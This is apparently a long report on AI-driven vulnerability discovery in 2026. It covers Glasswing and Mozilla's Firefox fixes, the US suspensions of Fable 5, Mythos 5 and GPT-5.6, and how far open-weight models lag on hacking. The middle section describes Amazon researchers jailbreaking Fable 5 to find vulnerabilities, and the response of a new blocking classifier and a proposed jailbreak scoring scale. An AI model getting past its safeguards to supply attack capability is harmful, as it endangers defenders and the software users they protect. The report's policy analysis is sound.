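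The number of exploited flaws did not change, though, and the exploited share falls when firms disclose more flaws and attackers exploit the same number. Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those, or 1.7%, within three months. If disclosures rise by 120% and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.8%. Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, described a similar pattern across the software industry on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), with many more CVEs but no growth in the number that attackers exploited.

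Mosk accepts that dilution explains the lower share and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". The evidence on attacks is also thin. In the main period, attackers exploited only eight flaws in Chinese products within three months of publication, compared with 59 at the firms with access. Exploitation of Chinese products usually comes to light much later, so Mosk repeated the analysis with the 26 other large firms. The results of that comparison are consistent with anything from a two-thirds fall to a rise of more than a third in the number of exploited flaws at the firms with access.

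The steady count is partly good news. Each disclosure tells attackers where a weakness was, and the number of flaws with public attack code rose by about two thirds, yet attackers did not respond with a large increase in attacks. But if early access had already prevented many break-ins, the number of zero-days should have fallen, and it had not. It may be too soon to expect a drop, because attackers had prepared most of the zero-days they used in summer 2026 before the launch.

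### Mozilla's 423 fixes in April

Mozilla, which is not among Mosk's 13 firms, has described its own work in unusual detail. On 21 April it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two days later, so early access got these fixes out before the public had a nearly comparable model.

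A flaw with a high rating does not necessarily let an attacker into someone's computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a walled-off part of the program, and that an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out of it. Mozilla rates flaws by the kind of crash they cause and does not try to build a working attack for each one, so that its engineers can spend the time on repairs. Two of the flaws Mozilla described were 15 and 20 years old.

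Mozilla had prepared to look for flaws with AI before it got Mythos Preview. Earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had produced too many false alarms to be useful. In February, after Anthropic sent it a first set of flaws, Mozilla built a system to find more and test them. The system gave each copy of the model one file and instructed it to find a flaw. The model then wrote and ran a test case, and the system discarded any suspected flaws it could not reproduce. It also removed duplicates and sent the remaining reports to engineers.

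Mozilla first ran this system with Opus 4.6, so switching to Mythos Preview was easy. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws that Mozilla repaired in Firefox 148. The twelvefold increase from 22 to 271 overstates the improvement in the model, because Mozilla had also improved its system and searched on a larger scale.

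In all, Mozilla repaired 423 security flaws in April:

| Source of the flaw | Fixes in April |
|---|---:|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other versions | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as fuzzers | about 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 flaws a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026. By a rough calculation, it fixed about as many in April as in the previous fourteen months combined. Mythos Preview found nearly three quarters of the April total.

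More than 100 people contributed code to repair the flaws, and others sorted reports, tested the repairs and managed the releases. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", as TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) reported. He argued that a program contains a finite number of flaws, so defenders could eventually find them all. Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they had not yet found all of Firefox's.

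### 217 fixes or 629?

Anthropic has also done its own searches of open-source software with its models, and those results look much worse. Garrity has tracked them through Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixed flaws out of 26,153 findings. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixed out of 37,966.

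These figures cover only part of Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) says on the accompanying dashboard that the ledger lists flaws that Claude models found in open-source software and that Anthropic or its contractors then handled. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of VulnCheck's criticism, points out that the ledger leaves out what Microsoft or Cisco find and repair in their own products. Firefox 150 alone included 271 repairs, more than the 217 fixed flaws VulnCheck counted in total, which confirms that the ledger omits such work.

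VulnCheck also counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic with the discovery. This count misses most of the partners' work too, because a firm that finds a flaw with Mythos Preview doesn't have to credit Anthropic. Mozilla filed the 316 flaws it found itself in Firefox 150, including some found by methods other than Mythos Preview, under three CVEs.

The total of 37,966 is a poor basis for a success rate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these candidates as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anybody checked it. A maintainer cannot repair a flaw that nobody has reported, so the number of reports is a fairer basis:

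| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, by VulnCheck's count of the ledger | 2,298 | 5,083 |
| Fixed, by VulnCheck's count of the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's dashboard | 421 | 629 |

VulnCheck and Anthropic give almost the same count of flaws Anthropic had reported by November (5,087 on the dashboard), but they disagree on how many of these flaws maintainers had fixed. Garrity noticed the mismatch in September and suspected careless record-keeping. The ledger may instead lag behind because Anthropic withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends. Anthropic's published definitions don't explain the gap. The gap matters for VulnCheck's claim that repairs have stalled, because the ledger shows 15 more fixes after early September and the dashboard shows 208.

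Maintainers had repaired few of the reported flaws, about 4% according to the ledger and 12% according to the dashboard. Many had had little time, because more than half of the reports had entered the ledger since early September. But even if all 629 patches were for the roughly 2,300 older reports, nearly three quarters of those reports would still have been open.

The criticism of quality is also partly right. Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but that figure includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. It also excludes the 3,225 reports, well over half of the total, that Anthropic sent to maintainers without this review. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, had examined 34 of Anthropic's reports by November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault,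 2026) reports that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed low-severity flaws. Projects that have been checked less heavily than curl may see better results. Claude's severity ratings also ran high. Of the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude had called 91.5% high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%.

Mosk and VulnCheck can both be right, because Mosk measured large firms repairing their own products, while VulnCheck measured third parties' reports to open-source projects. Outsiders can check less about the partners' private findings. Anthropic announced in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in a month. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was asking for trust without releasing details. The ledger now includes some of those details for open-source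 software, but not for the partners' 10,000 flaws.

### Why repair takes longer than discovery

A model can search thousands of files at once, but people have to review the suspected flaws one at a time, so the first backlog forms before any maintainer hears of them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, there were almost 9,000 more candidates, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more. Anthropic also had many confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported because it lacked the capacity.

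Waiting to report flaws also has drawbacks. In the September ledger, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them, so the work of checking and reporting them was largely wasted. It would be worse if an attacker found a flaw before it was reported.

In October, Anthropic began offering to send its models' reports straight to projects that want them, without checking them first. This moves reports from Anthropic's queue to the maintainers'. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), which describes the service, recommends it only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many others cannot. The $35 million fund for securing open-source software that Anthropic announced in August may help a little. It is far larger than the $4 million the company gave in April.

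A maintainer who accepts a report still has to work out why the flaw exists, write a fix, and check that it doesn't break anything else. This is slow even for rich companies. Mosk examined records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws found by researchers to software makers. Before the launch, the firms with access typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw reported this way, and they fixed only 28% within 90 days.

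They did not become slower afterwards compared with other firms, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source programs for users, also kept up, taking a median of one day to pass on a fix. Both results are impressive given how many more flaws the firms were repairing. But Mosk's data include only flaws that were eventually fixed, so they would not show whether the firms were leaving more of their new finds unrepaired. His estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month at the 13 firms. At that rate they would need 21 months to publish 10,000 flaws, though the 10,000 came from all of Anthropic's partners.

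The usual repair time is also longer than the nine weeks before Anthropic released a filtered model of the same class to the public. A flaw reported on 7 April and repaired in 110 days would stay open until late July. Mosk's monthly counts fit this pattern, since about 85% of the flaws that the 13 firms disclosed between April and September came out in June or later. During those months, defenders relied on the filters in public models to keep attackers from catching up.

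Finally, a repair protects only those who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. The time between publication and installation is called the patch gap. A browser can update itself, but a hospital may have to test each update on its own systems first. Microsoft disclosed about 100 flaws a month before Glasswing and 592 a month between June and September. In mid-November, CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities* listed 318 repairs in a single bulletin from Atlassian, whose products many companies use to manage projects and code. Mosk did not measure how many customers installed such updates, so the study would not distinguish a hospital that fell behind from one that kept up.

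### Who gained time

Early access helped most where one organisation could find a flaw, pay people to repair it and deliver the update itself. Mozilla could do all of this and had built its search system in advance. Google and Microsoft were in a similar position. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders if they can repair flaws and get updates to users quickly.

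Volunteer projects gained much less. They received thousands of reports, some of them wrong, but few extra people to handle them. The delay stops helping these projects once attackers get a comparable model, even if Anthropic's reviewers haven't yet reached their code. Small organisations that use software but don't develop it gained protection only if they installed the updates.

Access also differed by country. Mosk likens Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control, and warns that a country's software security may come to depend on access to foreign models. The study shows a wide gap in disclosures, although part of it arose because Chinese firms also lacked access to other American models. Chinese firms did get some indirect help from independent researchers, who helped find 142 flaws a month in the firms' products after the launch, up from 113 before it.

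People often use products made in other countries, so whether they benefited from Glasswing depended partly on who made those products. A government office in Beijing that runs Windows benefits from Microsoft's fixes if it installs them. A clinic in Ohio with a Chinese-made router had no such help from Glasswing, and attackers already use flaws in such routers to build large networks of infected devices.

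## Government control of model releases in the United States in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic alone decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld because the model was skilled at writing exploits. In June, the US government began making such decisions too. It kept two newer Anthropic models, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from most or all of their intended users for 13 to 19 days.

### A voluntary review

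On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a voluntary review of new models. He had been due to sign an earlier draft twelve days before. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled that signing at a few hours' notice, reportedly after calls from technology leaders including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Critics said the draft would slow American developers in the race with China, and some feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. The final version cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30 and kept a clause stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

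Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days, and can work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. Officials had 60 days to design this framework, so it did not yet exist when the government first restricted models.

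The order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does. If that stage lasted nine weeks, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, the public would wait about three months in total. Many people describe the 30 days as a delay before public release, including Hayes, Jolson and colleagues in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

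The order also gave federal agencies 30 days to issue new security instructions for government computers and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. Agencies also had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. This could spare maintainers some of the duplicate and mistaken reports that AI searches produce. But the order provided no new money. It directed the budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities, although fixing vulnerabilities already took longer than finding them.

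### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, as Reddie (2026) describes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

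At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, so some defenders may have waited longer for access than the public did. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn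 on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban had shut out cyber defenders in partner countries.

### Whether the danger justified the order

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives Sacks's account of the government's case. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, so the government reluctantly used export controls. Sacks thought the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable, and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

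Officials had some reason to be cautious. Anthropic had warned them in April about what models of this class could do, and Fable 5's safeguards were the main barrier stopping anyone with an account from using those capabilities. Nobody could know on the first day how much further an attacker might take the method. A two-week suspension of a hosted model can also be reversed, unlike a break-in at a hospital.

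But the evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers anything new turned out to be weak. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, but every other model Anthropic tested could do this too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

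Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached the same conclusion. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models already posed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). These comparisons cover only what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5. A more persistent attacker might have got more, although Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks reported by 30 June minor.

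In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so withdrawing models over a single one would, if done consistently, stop nearly all new releases. This argument is persuasive when a jailbreak unlocks only routine work, but it would not justify leaving a model online if one prompt unlocked its full ability to attack.

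The order was also poorly suited to the danger. The jailbreak affected Fable 5's safeguards, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which vetted defenders used with fewer safeguards by design. The order restricted access by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to verify it, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team lost access. Rozenshtein points out that export controls could keep some of Anthropic's own researchers from fixing the flaw that worried the government.

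### What people did with the time

Anthropic spent much of the suspension improving its safeguards. It trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the suspension improved safety only modestly.

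The dispute also led Anthropic to start drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily someone could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first point because a small, older model could do the same things. Such a scale could help officials judge the next report within days. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

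Defenders outside the company mostly saw the suspension as a loss. SC Media reported that on 14 June, Stamos and other security specialists sent Lutnick and the National Cyber Director an open letter asking them to lift the order. The signatories, who included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The letter eventually gathered nearly 150 signatures. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos said the government had set a precedent that American models could not do defensive security research.

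The immediate damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few security teams could have come to rely on it. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, including Mythos Preview. During the suspension, OpenAI also released a more capable version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Vetted defenders therefore had a good substitute, but this also weakens the government's case, because withdrawing Mythos 5 did little to contain an ability that a competitor was selling to similar customers.

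The longer-term harm could be greater. A bank may avoid building its security around a model that might not be available next month, and a developer may train its models to refuse useful security work if officials might treat that work as evidence of danger. Nineteen days is too short a time to tell whether either happened.

### GPT-5.6 and its twenty approved customers

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day Mythos 5 became partly available again. It came in three versions: Sol (the most capable), Terra (in between) and Luna (the fastest). OpenAI had shown government officials the models and its plans in advance, and the officials asked it to start with a small group. At first, only about 20 customers, all approved by the government, could use the models, and OpenAI did not name them.

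OpenAI agreed to the request but wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users. The company judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks and was below its risk threshold. But it also gave its own reason for going slowly, which was that it could not foresee everything people might do by combining Sol with other tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch that day. The government therefore probably caused the delay, even if OpenAI saw some use for it.

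CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI also continued its own testing with partners. Late on 7 July, it announced that all three versions would go public on 9 July, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirmed the broad release that day. Axios did not report any fault that OpenAI had to fix first. Officials learned more about the model, which may have justified a short delay, but a two-week preview limited to 20 customers gave hospitals and software makers little chance to strengthen their defences.

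| Model | Restriction began | Access in the meantime | Restriction eased or ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Fable 5 | 12 June | Nobody | 1 July, for the public | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | Nobody | 26 June, for a set of US organisations | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 approved customers | 9 July, for the public | 13 days |

All three delays were much shorter than the roughly 110 days that large firms in Glasswing had typically needed to fix a reported flaw.

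### Whether this was licensing

The White House denied that it had created a licensing system, under which companies would need permission before releasing a model. When Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", an official replied that no such permission was "required or granted" and that companies decided for themselves when to release their models.

Critics from both left and right disagreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argued that the executive order had created an involuntary system of prior approval. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, said the action against Fable 5 amounted to the mandatory clearance that the order had disclaimed, with even less process. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, describing the government's approach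 as "opaque, almost vibes-based".

Adam Conner makes the most detailed version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the steps together do. The government now sets the standards a model must meet, helps choose who gets it early and influences when the public may have it, and companies have seen what can happen to one that resists. Conner worries that a president could use this power to help allies, for example by giving a new model to one political party before an election and withholding it from the other.

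Lutnick's letter of 26 June stated that "a license will no longer be required" for the organisations on an attached list, so Anthropic had needed an actual licence until then. OpenAI received only a request, but it could reasonably infer that refusing would be risky. If Sacks' account is right, Anthropic received a binding order after declining to fix or withdraw Fable 5, the only refusal known from these weeks.

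The legal basis for the order to Anthropic is uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately by letter, as it did for sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply these laws to the mere use of a model.

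Whether export control laws apply to a hosted model depends largely on what crosses the border. The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as technology, but users of a hosted model never receive them. Some of the model's answers might qualify, such as instructions needed to build a hacking tool. It is harder to argue that every use of the model is an export, because export control laws have not traditionally covered foreigners using software on American servers. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend these laws to some remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted the government already had that power.

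The Commerce Department could instead have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the Harvard Law Review notes that the category for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025. The June executive order could not have replaced that rule either. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without authority from an existing or new law.

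Some observers suspected that the June order came from the administration's grudge against Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were also worried about the technology itself, though they treated OpenAI more gently.

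Anthropic and Conner both accept that the government may sometimes need to block a model. Anthropic wants Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts, and Conner wants any restriction to be temporary, public and open to challenge in court. They object mainly to how the government used its power. That objection is convincing, because developers cannot prepare to meet a standard they do not know, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it equally.

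### Open-weight models and the unpublished framework

On 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. Axios reported that the model impressed people in Silicon Valley by matching Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. The American restrictions could not affect GLM-5.2. Stamos told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for cutting each other off from their own models.

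GLM-5.2 was not necessarily a substitute for Mythos 5, which was much stronger than Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could do what the Amazon researchers had done, so attackers did not need Mythos 5 for that, and restricting Fable 5 could not keep that ability from anyone for long.

The permanent framework apparently has the same gap. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on 5 August that the framework would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, citing three anonymous people familiar with the policy. Companies had already met at the White House to review the framework. The administration finalised it in August but did not publish it, so outsiders still cannot confirm the exemption.

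Several groups have tried to find out what the framework contains. The advocacy organisation Protect Democracy announced a lawsuit on 2 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government answered with 132 pages of records, but they disclosed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unknown. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

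Secrecy also helps the companies that have seen the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. These developers are exempt from the review, but they cannot plan for the possibility that officials might end the exemption if their models become capable enough.

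There are practical reasons for leaving open models out, since they have generally been less capable than the best hosted ones and a voluntary American review would have little influence over a developer in Beijing. Still, the exemption is hard to defend for American developers whose open models approach the threshold. Testing before release matters more for these models than for a hosted model such as Fable 5, because nobody can recall published weights, while Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours.

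The government would also have trouble making such a test compulsory. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

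### Approval in China and in Congress

China already requires a form of approval. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company offering a public service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, in practice before launch. The assessment focuses considerably on political content, so it serves partly as censorship, and passing it does not guarantee that a model is safe from misuse by hackers. The rule covers services offered to the public in mainland China and does not in itself stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights that people elsewhere can download.

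Members of Congress have proposed laws that would give approval of model releases a legal basis. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models. It could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Neither was law as of 4 December.

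Either bill could give developers the settled procedure they lacked in June, if Congress also required officials to publish their standards and explain their decisions. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and Sacks estimated in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China. If he is right, Chinese developers could match today's best American models before the new regulator reviews any model.

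## How soon open-weight models catch up, and the delayed release of GLM-5.3

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. It sets a rough limit on how long one company's restraint or one government's order can keep a capability from spreading. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the lag at three to seven months. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because it had become so good at hacking.

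### How researchers measure the lag

The basic method is to test an open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and compare their release dates. Epoch AI uses this method to compare general ability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 points, behind the best models overall. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) put the lag since January at four months, or 8 points.

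The estimated lag for any single model is very sensitive to its score. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, it would have been level with a model more than eight months older. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the gap between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Averaging over several models helps, but a change in the lag from three months to four is too small to count as a trend.

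Points don't convert neatly into months either. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. By that comparison, four months looks rather low.

All these estimates also measure past lags, meaning how old a closed model's ability was when an open-weight model matched it. They don't directly measure how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. If closed models have just made an unusually large jump, the next lag may be longer than the last.

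### Four to seven months on hacking tasks

The lag in hacking ability matters more for the 2026 restrictions than the lag in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models.

AISI first used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little knowledge of security, while eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

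AISI then tested the models on attacks against simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that it had also used to test Mythos Preview. With up to 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not the leading model for hacking even when it came out.

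AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It warns that its findings don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Other estimates are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. A separate study measured the longest hacking task each model could complete, based on how many hours it would take a human expert. It put GLM-5, an older model, 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4 AI's account of Clark's newsletter. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months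 behind on the cyber version of its index.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average of the best | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
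| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, many benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures for the lag on hacking come from different tests, so they don't establish that it narrowed until July and then widened again. Taken at face value, the results from AISI's short tasks and Epoch AI's index would put both GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August at roughly the level of closed models from early 2026. That would mean GLM-5.3 barely improved on GLM-5.2, yet it scored more than twice as high on a test of writing exploits. AISI's comparison of 2025 with 2026 is better evidence of a trend because AISI made both measurements, though it rests on only two recent models.

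### Why the real gap may be longer, or shorter

Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on the questions in a public benchmark. CAISI therefore tested GLM-5.2 on both a public set of software repair tasks and PortBench, an unpublished set of tasks that require rewriting a program in another programming language.

| Model | Public software test | Private software test |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
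| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. The two tests use different kinds of tasks, so familiarity with the public questions may not explain the whole difference. But the public result alone made GLM-5.2 look much closer to the best closed models than it was.

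Long tasks also tend to widen the gap, because a model that makes a small mistake at step 11 may never reach step 12. In joint tests by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network without help. Moonshot released it as a hosted model on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published these first results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights.

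The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. A model can therefore earn partial marks on many tasks without finishing any, so its score alone doesn't show whether it could complete a break-in.

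Unreleased models lengthen the real lag further. Epoch AI can compare only models it has scores for, and closed developers often have better ones in-house. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview in March, before the public knew it existed. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch AI thinks the true lag may exceed four months because of such unreleased models. For a defender with early access, the head start begins on the first day of access, even if the model never goes on sale.

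For attackers, the lag may be shorter than measured. CAISI tested the American models with their filters off, but criminals with ordinary accounts have to use them with the filters on. An attacker might find a downloaded model more useful than a stronger hosted one that refuses to write an exploit. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks that described no criminal purpose. AISI also says its tests probably understate the capabilities of open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

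### What it costs to run an open-weight model

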